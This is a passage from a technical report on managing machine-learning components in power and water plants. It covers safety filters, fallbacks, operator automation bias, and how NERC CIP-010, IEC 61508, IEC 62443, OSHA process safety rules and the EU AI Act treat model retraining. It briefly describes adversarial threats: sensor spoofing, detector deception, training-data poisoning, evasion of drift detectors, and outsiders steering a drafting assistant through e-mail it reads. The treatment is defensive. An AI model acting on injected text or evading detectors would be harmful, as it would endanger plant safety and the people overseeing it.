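Limits that depend on the plant's condition also depend on its sensors. If an intruder makes the level gauge read more than 160 mm low, the gauge will still show less than 3,440 mm when the true level reaches 3,600 mm, so the simple controller won't take over. With the backup gauge away for repair, the intruder on the tank's radio link could do this in under an hour without triggering the physics check. The float switch would still close the inlet because it has its own wiring. Some filters also depend on other models. The one in *SEO* (2023) evaluates its safety limits using state estimates that models generate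 from sensor data.

Advice often isn't a number, so a range check can't catch its errors. ERCOT expects machine learning to give its operators real-time recommendations at critical moments, and a range check couldn't detect that a recommendation to reconnect one line before another had the order wrong. Numerical advice can also do harm while staying within its limits. The load forecast of 18,500 MW on a day when demand reached 20,000 MW was well within the forecaster's limits of 8,000 and 24,000 MW.

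*Human-AI Safety* proposes extending safety filters to conversations with language models. In its hypothetical example, the filter changes a chatbot's cooking advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Such a filter has to predict what a person will do with the advice, which is much harder than predicting a water level. A more practical safeguard is to check the operator's command. An interlock that stops anyone earthing a live line works whether the mistake came from an engineer or a language model.

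A missed alarm is harder to contain, because there is no action to limit or correct. If an attacker keeps a leak detector silent, protections on its output do nothing to stop the leak. This gap is serious because, on present evidence, the most credible threat is an attacker deceiving a detector to hide another attack. The company can keep its old fixed alarm for high night flow alongside the learned detector. It can also open a hydrant once a month to see whether the detector responds, though this tests for ordinary failure, not a carefully calculated attack.

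### What functional safety standards say

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, gives little help with learned components. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) concludes that engineers can't apply it to neural-network control software because it doesn't recommend AI techniques. *AI at work* (2021) notes that for safety-critical functions, even an ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI refers readers back to classic protections such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches into it.

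ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used in design. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I needs only existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known set of adequate methods.

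The TS 22440 series is meant to provide the missing requirements, but it is unfinished. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as a project. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, though IEC (2026) still lists it as in development, and IEC registered the final text of Part 3, on software, in June. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* gives BSI's draft scope of Part 1, which covers Class I software, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. Owners therefore can't fully apply the new edition to a Class II component until that series is finished. The scope excludes Class III software, although the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs it. A fitted straight line would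 probably be Class I, and a large language model is hard to classify as anything but Class III.

The draft also requires engineers to consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis, but leaves defences against them to security standards such as IEC 62443. For now, the easiest arrangement to justify is a conventional safety function protecting equipment that a learned component controls.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't explain when advice becomes a decision. If a reviewer routinely approves a language model's switching steps without checking them, the model is making the safety decision in practice.

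### The operator as a safeguard

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) expects that assistance systems normally won't need a safety integrity level (SIL) if a person can always override them. But according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 can apply to decision-support tools whose errors may affect safety. Being able to override an assistance system makes it safe only if people notice its errors in time.

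Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking, gives reason to doubt that people will catch wrong outputs. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task. Those with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid missed events that the aid failed to report. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. Mosier and colleagues had found similar errors among professional pilots a year earlier, so trained operators may make them too.

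Alarm load makes checking harder. The ABOD detector in Ozbek and colleagues' tests would give about 340 false alarms a day, or 14 an hour. ISA-18.2, a widely used standard for alarm management, treats about 12 alarms an hour from all sources as the most one operator can manage. A detector with far fewer false alarms can also lose operators' trust. If it gives five a day and the plant has two real faults a month, only about one alarm in 76 is real. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to compare false alarms with real faults, because a detector's recall doesn't count false alarms.

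An attacker can also target the approval step. Help Net Security reports that plants often approve field changes by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice. It also reports that one in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfake social engineering aimed at site personnel. Approving a safety-related setpoint therefore requires stronger proof of identity than a familiar voice.

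Operators are most useful when they have time and a separate source of information. A scheduler who receives a strange forecast for tomorrow can compare it with another supplier's and call the weather service, but nobody can make such checks in the tenth of a second before a relay trips.

### Reverting to the fallback

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but let them choose the numbers. For the load forecaster, the fallback's error is a sensible starting point. If the fallback is last week's demand, corrected for temperature, and it is usually off by 4%, the utility could switch to it when the model's average error over seven days exceeds 4%. Switching at 3% would replace the model with a less accurate forecast.

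This test is slow because the utility learns the actual demand only afterwards. The utility also needs triggers that switch to the fallback immediately, such as missing inputs, an unexpected file hash or a temperature outside the training range. The fallback must not share the fault that triggered the switch. If the weather feed were wrong, for example, the forecaster's fallback would have the same fault. An attacker who can trip the threshold at will can keep a plant on its less efficient fallback, so staff should investigate repeated switches before they loosen the threshold.

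A learned component usually falls back to conventional automation, which is much easier to run than a plant with no central control. If an intrusion or a failure takes out the conventional system too, operators have to run the plant manually, and few owners seem ready for that. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on another SANS survey, of 696 practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

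Even 48 hours of manual operation may be too short. Christopher (2025) reports in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* that 22% of incidents took two to seven days to remediate after containment, and 19% took more than a month. Some plants will have returned to normal production before remediation was complete, so these figures don't show exactly how long manual operation has to last.

In an earlier, more encouraging survey, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations in 2023 had documented and exercised a plan for operating manually or at reduced capacity during an incident. But a plant with such a plan may still be unable to keep it going for two days. Suppose a water company has 12 pumping stations that each need one person on site. With 12-hour shifts, it needs 24 trained people a day. If it has only 15, it can't run all the stations by hand for even one day.

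Security chiefs are more confident than the people who would do the work. All of the chiefs surveyed in 2026 expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of their office IT, and 62% expected to do so temporarily on manual controls. The comparison is imperfect because the sample of chiefs was smaller and an IT compromise can be less severe than losing central control of the plant. But the chiefs required plant managers and frontline staff to attend only 58% of their tabletop exercises, while they required enterprise IT security to attend 83%.

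Learned components can make this worse over time, because operators lose manual skills they no longer use, as CISA and ASD's ACSC warn. Many plants already have few people to spare. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports SANS's advice to test resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode. A plant with a learned controller could also schedule regular shifts with the controller switched off, starting on quiet days when experienced staff are available.

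## What counts as a change to a model

Engineers design limits, safety systems and fallbacks to suit a specific model. If the company in the tank example retrains its learned controller and the level then reaches 3,600 mm five times a year instead of once, the tank will overflow about once in 20 years instead of once in 100. The company will redo the safety study only if retraining counts as a change under its procedures.

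### Three definitions

Under the simplest definition, a model has changed if any item in its approved record, such as a version number, a setting or a file hash, differs from what engineers find on the system today. A computer can make this comparison every night, and two auditors will get the same answer. But the comparison misses changes to anything the record leaves out.

The second definition compares behaviour. Engineers keep a behavioural baseline, which is a recorded set of inputs with the approved model's outputs and error rates on them, and run the present model on the same inputs. If f is the approved model and g the present one, a change has occurred if

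|g(x) − f(x)| > δ for at least one recorded input x

where δ is the largest difference the owner is willing to ignore. It can't be zero, because the same weights can give slightly different results on a different processor. The choice of inputs usually matters more than δ. A retrained forecaster may match the old one on a year of ordinary days and differ by 9% in an ice storm, which the comparison will miss if the baseline contains no ice storm.

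Language models' drafts vary at random, so engineers can compare error rates instead, for example by counting how many of 200 drafts contain an unsafe step. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

The third definition compares risk. If event i happens pᵢ times a year and costs cᵢ each time, the expected yearly harm is

Σ pᵢcᵢ

and a change has occurred if this sum, or the worst event in it, is materially different. This is closest to what an owner cares about. It also needs frequencies and costs that nobody knows precisely, so two competent engineers can disagree about whether anything has changed.

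### Six cases

The table applies the three definitions to some things that commonly happen to learned components.

| Case | Does a recorded item differ? | Does behaviour differ? | Does risk differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Yes, the hash of the weights | Usually, but perhaps only slightly | Up or down |
| Moved alarm threshold | Only if the record includes the threshold | Yes, for scores between the old and new thresholds | Up or down |
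| Recalibrated upstream sensor | Not in the component's own record | Not for the same reading, but yes for the same water level | Possibly up |
| Vendor's silent cloud update | No | Probably, but the utility can't easily test it | Unknown |
| New prompt or data source | Only if the record includes it | Usually | Often up |
| Drift, with nothing altered | No | No | Up |

The first two definitions can lead to very different conclusions about retraining. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights, so two runs on identical data produce files with different hashes, although the outputs may be nearly the same. If retraining changes the 240 MW in the simple demand formula to 250 MW, the forecast for a 35 °C afternoon rises only from 3,480 to 3,500 MW.

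The risk of raising the alarm threshold is hard to judge because few plants could say how many more faults the detector would miss. Suppose that raising the threshold on the pump detector from 0.7 to 0.8 prevents 100 false alarms a year, each costing €200 of crew time, but the detector misses one more worn bearing every two years, at €50,000 each. The company saves €20,000 a year and loses €25,000 a year. If the detector misses one more bearing every five years, the loss falls to €10,000 a year and the higher threshold is worthwhile.

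Correcting a sensor can make a model perform worse. Suppose a technician finds that a level gauge has been reading 200 mm too high and recalibrates it. The leak detector was trained on the wrong readings, so the correct ones now differ from its training data, and it may raise false alarms or miss a leak. The instrument shop will log the recalibration, but nobody will connect it with the detector unless the inventory lists that gauge among the detector's inputs.

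A utility that buys its forecasts from a cloud vendor usually can't run last year's inputs through the vendor's new model, so it has to wait for errors to appear in the new forecasts. If the average daily error rises from 3% to 4%, and daily errors have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the increase takes about 16 days to reach twice its standard error.

A new prompt can change a model's behaviour without altering its weights. For example, the assistant that drafts switching steps might leave out an earthing step if someone tells it to keep every plan under ten steps. A new data source can raise the risk even if the old requests still produce the same drafts. If the assistant can now read contractors' e-mail, people outside the utility can write text that influences its drafts. Ampyx Cyber advises utilities to ask which changes to models, prompts, data sources, integrations,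 permissions and vendor features can alter behaviour. Most configuration records cover far fewer items than this.

Drift is not a change under the first two definitions, because the model's files and its output for any given input stay the same while its errors grow. Nobody has a reason to file a change request when this happens, so a procedure that begins with one can't detect drift, and the utility needs separate monitoring to do so.

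### CIP-010-4 and its five items

The mandatory rules on configuration changes for the North American grid are in NERC's CIP-010. The version now in force, *CIP-010-4*, uses the first definition. It requires a utility to keep a baseline of five items for its high- and medium-impact systems. The table shows what a utility might record for a server that runs the utility's own load forecaster, assuming the server is in scope under CIP-002.

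| Baseline item | Entry for the server | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, or firmware if there is none, with version | Linux, with its release number | Same |
| Commercial or open-source software that someone intentionally installed, with version | ONNX Runtime, with its release number | Same |
| Custom software | Load forecaster | Same, unless the utility also records a version or hash |
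| Network ports that other devices can reach | One port, for sending forecasts | Same |
| Security patches | List of patches | Same |

When a change departs from the baseline, the utility has several duties:

- It must authorise and document the change.
- Before the change, it must work out which security controls could be affected. These are the controls that CIP-005 requires around networks and that CIP-007 requires on the systems themselves. Afterwards it must verify that they still work and document the result.
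- It must update the baseline within 30 days.
- Before installing an operating system, firmware, commercial or open-source software or a patch, it must verify who supplied the file and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so.
- For high-impact systems, it must first test the change where technically feasible, either in a test environment or in production with as little disruption as possible.

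The utility must also check high-impact systems for departures from the baseline at least every 35 days and investigate any that nobody authorised.

None of these duties concerns a model's accuracy. A utility could comply fully by authorising new weights, testing them on a copy of the server, and confirming that the firewall and passwords still work, yet install a forecaster that is wrong by 20%. The baseline doesn't include relay settings either, so CIP-010-4 would not require the careful procedure for raising a relay's trip threshold from 600 to 720 amperes, which comes from protection engineering.

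### Are new weights software?

CIP-010-4's change requirements don't mention learned models, so whether they apply to retraining depends partly on whether weights count as software.

The argument for treating weights as software begins with their effect on a program's output. If an engineer writes the demand formula into a script, the figure of 240 MW is part of the script. Moving the figure to a separate file leaves the forecasts unchanged, so it seems odd that editing it should then need less control. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), which also preserves the explanations of earlier versions, says that custom software may include scripts written for local functions. Some model files are also programs themselves. Python's pickle format, for example, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. The stated purpose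 of CIP-010-4 also supports the argument, since it is to prevent and detect unauthorised changes in order to protect systems from a compromise that could lead to misoperation, and malicious weights could cause misoperation.

On the other hand, a program reads a plain file of weights as it reads relay settings or a holiday calendar, and the computer doesn't execute the file. If every file that affects a program's output were software, the utility would have to authorise each morning's weather data. The drafters describe the software-monitoring item in the new version of the standard as the traditional monitoring of changes to "executable code". The original five items also suit the purpose of finding unpatched programs and open ports, and a file of numbers creates neither.

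The second reading fits the wording better when the file contains only numbers, but it fits badly when the vendor builds the weights into a program. If a relay's fault classifier is part of its firmware, for example, a new firmware version departs from the baseline regardless of how the weights are classified.

Classifying weights as software might make little difference for models that utilities build themselves. The baseline must include versions for commercial and open-source software, but not for custom software. An entry that reads "load forecaster" therefore stays accurate when the utility upgrades the model from version 4.2 to 4.3. A strict auditor could argue that the utility has removed one piece of custom software and installed another. The utility can avoid this dispute by adding a hash of the model file to the entry, so that the monthly check reveals the new file.

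A purchased forecasting model gets more scrutiny because its version number is in the baseline. But if the vendor changes the model without changing that number, for example by delivering new weights, the baseline won't show the change.

### CIP-010-5 and the behaviour of security controls

FERC approved the next version, CIP-010-5, in March 2026 in Order No. 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards*. The order approves eleven revised standards that make it easier to use virtual machines and containers (packages that hold an application and everything it needs to run). An application run this way may start on a different server each day, so a list of the software on each server is less useful.

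CIP-010-5 therefore drops the mandatory baseline. The drafters argue that the old rules were meant to ensure changes were authorised, and that updating a list within 30 days did little for security. They also found the list's five items too narrow, which left out important settings such as those that isolate virtual machines on a shared computer. NERC's *Final Draft of CIP-010-5* (2024) replaces the list with a new requirement, which has the same wording in NERC's *CIP-010-5*. Utilities must authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" serving CIP-005 or CIP-007. Each utility defines which changes those are, and physical and procedural controls don't count.

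NERC has thus moved from the first definition to the second, but only for security controls. In the drafters' example, a user who picks a new password hasn't changed how the control behaves, but an administrator who changes the password policy has.

Before closing a change, the utility must verify that it hasn't harmed the altered controls. Utilities must still test changes to high-impact systems beforehand, except in certain emergencies. They must still check the source and integrity of software before installing it. They must still monitor high-impact systems every 35 days, now for unauthorised changes in seven areas that include software, malware protection, security alerts and accounts. The text sets no deadline for authorisation, so a utility can make an urgent change first and authorise it afterwards.

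#### Retraining an intrusion detector

Suppose a control centre uses a learned detector to meet CIP-007's requirement on malicious code. Retraining the detector can change which files it blocks, so it seems to alter the behaviour of a security control. In the rationale, however, the drafters exclude regular signature updates to anti-malware software, because these don't change the control's configuration in a way that alters its behaviour. A vendor could argue that new weights are the modern kind of signature update, so they should be excluded too.

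One important weakness in the comparison is that a new signature normally adds one pattern to the list and leaves the rest alone, whereas new weights can change how the detector classifies any file, including malware it caught the day before. Tests by Kus and colleagues showed how far recall can fall when the training data leave out a kind of attack. The argument for treating retraining as a change to the control is therefore stronger, and a utility that does so would have to verify that the new detector isn't worse. This is the only place where CIP-010-5 could require something like a performance test of a model.

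A utility could authorise an automatic retraining process once, instead of signing off every update, and have the process verify each new detector before use. The examples of evidence in CIP-010-5 include records that authorise a system to make changes automatically.

Other detectors may fall outside the requirement. CIP-010-5 names only CIP-005 and CIP-007, so it appears not to cover a detector that looks for false readings in process data, unless the utility counts that detector towards one of those two standards. It also appears not to cover a learned detector that a utility uses solely for CIP-015-1, the standard on monitoring inside the network. The *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, lists CIP-015-1 as taking effect in October 2028.

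#### Retraining a load forecaster

New weights for a load forecaster don't alter any security control, so CIP-010-5 probably doesn't require anyone to authorise them. This applies even if the forecast feeds the scheduling program directly and an error could leave the grid short of power. The table below compares the two versions for a high-impact control centre. Its answers are interpretations, because neither version's change requirements mention learned models.

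| Change | Must the utility authorise it under CIP-010-4? | And under CIP-010-5? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights file for its own load forecaster | Probably not | Probably not |
| New version of a vendor's forecasting package | Yes, the version number differs | Only if it alters a security control, for example by opening a port |
| New weights for a malware detector, same version number | Probably not | Arguably yes |
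| New alert threshold on the malware detector | No | Yes, if it alters how the control behaves |
| New alarm threshold for pump vibration | No | No |
| Recalibrated thermometer | No | No |
| New prompt for the switching assistant | No | Only if the prompt is itself a security control |
| Silent update of a cloud forecast | No | No |
| Drift | No | No |

The second row shows that the new version can reduce control over ordinary software. Today, a vendor's update to a forecasting package is a departure from the baseline. From 2028, a utility will be able to decide that the same update alters no security control and needs no authorisation. Many utilities will probably treat it as a change anyway, because the drafters include software updates in their examples and expect baselines to remain a common way of detecting unauthorised changes.

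NERC wrote CIP-010 to protect systems from compromise, and the narrower scope lets security staff concentrate on changes that could let an intruder in. But a utility could mistake compliance with CIP-010 for evidence that it controls changes to its models.

#### Devices that can't report their own changes

The monitoring duty in CIP-010-5 applies "per system capability". NERC told FERC that this phrase is for systems that can't perform a required action, and gave the example of a firmware-based "black box" with few settings. A sealed network monitor with a vendor's model inside could fit that description, and the utility would then have to find some other protection.

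FERC objected that utilities could grant themselves such exceptions with little oversight. It directed NERC to set clear criteria, require utilities to report each exception and the alternative protection, and send FERC an annual summary. The reports should show how many systems utilities can't fully monitor, but not how many of those contain learned components.

#### When the new version takes effect

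CIP-010-5 becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028. NERC's plan sets the date as the start of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after FERC's order takes effect. FERC issued the order on 19 March 2026, but the Federal Register gives its effective date as 26 May 2026. ReliabilityFirst also lists the July date, as does Ontario's grid operator, IESO, in *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026).

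US utilities can adopt the new standards early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, by notifying their regional body. The first of these dates is in late November 2026. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) announces an advisory session at which utilities can ask about early adoption. A utility that adopts early should decide beforehand whether to keep its baselines, since they may be its only record of when a vendor last updated a forecasting model.

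### Replacement in kind

In US chemical plants and refineries, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes that hold more than set amounts of hazardous chemicals. The employer must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect such a process. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the people it affects before the process restarts.

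The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A plant that replaces a failed pump with one of the same flow, pressure rating and materials doesn't have to repeat the safety review. The exemption works because engineers know from long experience how pumps fail and what a pump's specification has to include.

Whether a retrained model counts as a replacement in kind depends on its specification. If the specification is the hash of the weights, only an identical copy counts, and every retraining needs a full review. If it requires only an average error below 3%, almost any competent model counts. Two forecasters with an average error of 2.1% would then be interchangeable, even if the largest hourly error was 11.4% for one and 19% for the other. The second could leave a plant without enough power on the worst day of the year.

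A useful specification lies between these extremes. It would set limits for each operating condition, include the worst error under attack within S as well as the average error, and fix the model's inputs and how its output is used. The exemption then resembles the behaviour definition, with the specification supplying the test inputs and δ. But a model can still differ in a way nobody thought to specify, which is much less likely with a pump.

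The rule handles a moved threshold well. An alarm limit on a covered process is part of that process's technology, so changing it normally requires a review, whether an engineer or a training program chose the old value. Drift is harder to handle because the plant hasn't replaced anything. A different raw material does count as a change, and reviewers could check whether any model was trained on data from the old one.

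### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of international security standards for industrial control systems. Owners follow it voluntarily unless a contract or law requires them to. Several parts of the series include provisions on change, with different duties for owners, system builders and product suppliers.

The 2010 edition of IEC 62443-2-1, which is written for owners, requires a change management system in which people who understand both the plant and its controls review proposed changes for their effect on cyber security and on health, safety and the environment. It also says owners should integrate this system with their process safety procedures. A second edition with reorganised requirements followed in 2024. The 2010 approach is close to the third definition because reviewers judge the risk of the change itself, and it could cover a new prompt as well as a new relay. However, reviewers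 only see changes that someone proposes, so they would miss an unannounced cloud update.

IEC 62443-3-3, which covers the capabilities of a control system, calls for systems that can detect, record, report and protect against unauthorised changes to software and to "information at rest", meaning stored data. This covers a weights file whether it counts as software or as data. The scaling file and the alarm threshold are also stored data, so the requirement can protect the entire learned component if the owner includes all its files in the check. It doesn't prevent an authorised person from installing a bad model.

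IEC 62443-4-1, the part of the series for suppliers, requires change control during product development, so a vendor that retrains a detector should have a record of it. The owner may never see this record unless the purchase contract provides for it, which is another reason for the disclosure clause described earlier.

### Substantial modification

The EU AI Act defines "substantial modification" with systems that learn in mind. Before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that develops or sells it, must assess it against the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance and the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that first assessment, or if it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The system then needs a new assessment.

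The high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that detects dangerous pressure in a water main could be a safety component, but an ordinary load forecaster probably isn't.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends more on risk than on what the records show. New weights with a new hash aren't a substantial modification if the system still meets all the requirements. Those requirements include accuracy, robustness and cyber security, so retraining that reduces the average error but makes the model much more vulnerable to adversarial inputs could be a substantial modification. A prompt can change the system's purpose without changing the model. If a vendor assessed a general assistant for searching manuals and a utility instructs it to decide when a main is safe to pressurise, the utility has changed its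 purpose and may take on the provider's duties.

For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act explicitly provides that a change to the system or its performance isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A model that the vendor retrains every quarter at its own offices may not count as a system that "continues to learn", but the general definition of substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned for in the first assessment.

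Without this exemption, each quarterly retraining would need a new assessment, so vendors would retrain less often and customers would be left with models that had drifted. But the exemption also shifts most of the assessment work to the original plan, because the assessor has to judge models that don't exist yet. An assessor can't test a promise to "improve the model periodically". Suppose instead that the vendor of a leak detector commits to retraining every three months on the same sensors, keeping the alarm threshold between 0.65 and 0.75, and releasing a new version only if it finds a leak of 0.5 m³ per minute within two hours under the agreed attack test. The assessor can examine these limits, and the customer can check each release against them.

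## How to approve, release and reverse a model change

A utility can adapt its procedure for changing relay settings to retrained models. Most of the steps still apply, but engineers can't work out the effect of new weights by reading the file, so they have to test the model.

The load forecaster from the inventory, for example, is now running version 4.2. In July 2026 a new data centre starts to draw a steady 300 MW, about 2% of the average load of 15,000 MW. By late August the forecaster's average error has risen from 2.1% to 3%. The table shows the steps from there to a new version.

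| Step | Kept from existing OT practice | Added for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Written request with a reason | Drift monitoring |
| Change class | Separate routes for routine, major and emergency changes | Rules on which parts of the component may change in each class |
| Data review | Check that drawings and settings are current | Check of where the training records came from |
| Baseline tests | Simulated faults on the new settings | Case-by-case comparison of the old and new versions |
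| Robustness retest | Nothing comparable | A fresh attack search against the new version |
| Approval | Second engineer and operations | A list of known regressions, and agreement from those who use the output |
| Signed release | Revision number and checksum | One signed package of weights, scaling, thresholds and code |
| Observation | Tests during the outage | Weeks of running beside the old version |
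| Acceptance or reversal | Old settings file kept at hand | Reversal limits set in advance, and a rehearsed return to the old package |

### Drift monitoring as the trigger

The utility learns the actual demand a day later, so it can monitor the forecaster's errors directly. Suppose the daily error normally has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The 28-day average then has a standard error of 1/√28, or about 0.19 points, and an alarm set two standard errors above the normal average goes off at about 2.5%. A lasting rise to 3% will almost certainly trigger it within a month.

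Each check also has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. With 13 checks a year on each of 40 models, that makes about 12 false alarms a year, and probably more, because a heatwave raises the error for several days. Detectors that work without the correct answers can do much worse. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) reports that, on wireless data, the best established detector had an F1 score of 0.70 at deciding when to retrain, and the others scored 0.49 to 0.63. The paper's own two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.88 with no false alarms, but nobody seems to have tried them on grid data.

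A monitor can also stay silent because someone calibrated it badly. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which describes a forecaster for cloud computing loads, reports that its first alarm never went off. The rule required the error to exceed its normal level by one standard deviation, about 0.03, but the typical rise was only about 0.005. Records with zero load had also inflated the normal level. A utility can catch such mistakes by replaying an old month with 300 MW added to the demand and checking that the alarm sounds. This test won't cover every case, since *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that some patterns of drift evade commonly used detectors.

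The alternative is to retrain on a schedule. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compares a company's monthly retraining of its capacity forecasts with retraining after drift alarms, and finds little difference in accuracy in most cases. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) found that even models he never retrained lost less than 5% of their accuracy, and he suggests retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data. But he trained these models on thousands of retail and other series at once. A simpler method fitted to each series separately lost accuracy steadily as the retraining interval grew, and a utility forecasting its own load may be closer to that case.

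Evidence from an energy network favours retraining more strongly. In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) trained eight forecasting models on 2020 data from a district heating network in Munich. Retraining the models after drift alarms cut their average error by 4.4% in 2021 and by 18.4% in 2024, but two of the eight got worse over the four years. A drift alarm should therefore trigger a change request rather than automatically install a new model.

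### Change class and data review

The forecasting team proposes either retraining the model with extra weight on the last eight weeks or adding the data centre's own consumption schedule as an input. Retraining doesn't change the code, the inputs or how the output is used, so the utility treats it as a routine change. Adding the schedule makes the forecast depend on a customer's file that could arrive late or contain errors, so it is a major change and requires a new review of the fallback and the threat model. The team starts with retraining. The emergency class is for withdrawing a model or restoring an approved version, which the shift supervisor can do at once and document afterwards.

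Retraining after an alarm gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the next version of the model. The alarm shows that the data no longer match the model, but not why. If someone has altered the demand records, an automatic retraining process will treat the alteration as drift and fit the next version to the altered records.

Drift alarms are a poor guide to which records are poisoned. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports simulated poisoning of models that adapt continuously to traffic from networked devices. No drift alarm coincided with a poisoned record when the attack consisted of wrong labels, and only one of 24 alarms did in one test with added noise. Attackers can also target the drift detector itself. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against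 the accompanying drift detectors, so the detector needs separate testing.

The reviewers therefore look for a physical cause before they accept the new records. A steady 300 MW adds up to 223,200 MWh in August. The data centre's revenue meter, which doesn't report through the historian, should show about that much. If it shows far less, the utility has a metering fault or an intruder, and retraining would hide the problem.

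The records used for testing need separate protection. Ozbek and colleagues contaminated their detectors' training data but kept the data for setting thresholds clean, which they warn may be optimistic where the same error reaches every part of a dataset. The utility can keep its behavioural baseline in a different archive that the people and programs preparing training data can't write to.

### Why an unchanged average score is not enough

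Some systems already block bad retrained models automatically. *Distributed Edge-to-Cloud Architecture for Continual Harmonic Load Modeling* (2026) describes a model of the electrical load at a residential site that retrains when its accuracy falls below 80%. It sends the new coefficients to a central server only if they reach 80% accuracy on fresh measurements. This check is a sensible minimum, but it would accept a version that fails in cases the old one handled well.

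Suppose an old model and a new one each get 300 of 10,000 cases wrong, so both are 97% accurate. If none of the errors overlap, the models disagree in 600 cases, or 6%, and the new model gets 300 cases wrong that the old one got right. If the errors were unrelated, there would be about 291 such cases. Models that learn from similar data usually share many of their errors, so the real number tends to be lower, but it can't be calculated from the two accuracy scores.

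*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such a case a negative flip and defines the rate as

negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

For the forecaster, the engineers count an hour as acceptable if the error is below 8%, which the utility's reserves can cover. Their baseline has 10,000 recorded hours. A model that expects the data centre would score worse on hours recorded before July, so the engineers add 300 MW to the demand in those hours, in both the inputs and the correct answers. They then compare version 4.2 with the retrained version 4.3.

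| Condition | Hours | Acceptable under 4.2 | Acceptable under 4.3 | Acceptable under 4.2 but not 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | 9,000 | 8,800 | 8,850 | 60 |
| Heatwave | 600 | 540 | 570 | 10 |
| Severe cold | 400 | 360 | 280 | 95 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 9,700 | 165 |

Both versions score 97% overall, but in severe cold the score falls from 90% with the old version to 70% with the new one. The extra weight on eight summer weeks is a likely cause. The team drops that weighting, adds 300 MW to the older training records instead, and trains version 4.4. This version meets the utility's rule, which allows no condition to lose more than one percentage point and requires an engineer to look at every hour that got worse.

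Research on other kinds of model shows that such regressions are common even when the new version is clearly better. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small language models. In five pairs from the same model families, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of 500 programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, but the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the tasks that the old ones had solved. A utility that upgrades its switching assistant should expect similar regressions and rerun the requests that the old version handled correctly.

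Sheng and Lu tested several signs that might warn which answers an update will make worse, including low confidence and large differences between the versions. None worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of the three cases they highlight, this caught 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but the other two brought no clear gain. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that even a classifier's high-confidence answers can flip, so confidence is an unreliable guide for classifiers too. It also finds that flips are most likely when developers add new categories, as a vendor would when training a fault classifier to recognize a new fault.

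Developers can reduce negative flips during training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds that fine-tuning on old and new data together produces many such flips, and proposes blending the old and new weights. Positive-congruent training penalises the new model for departing from the old model's correct answers. Either method may help a team that keeps failing the baseline test, but the test is still necessary.

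### How many trials are enough

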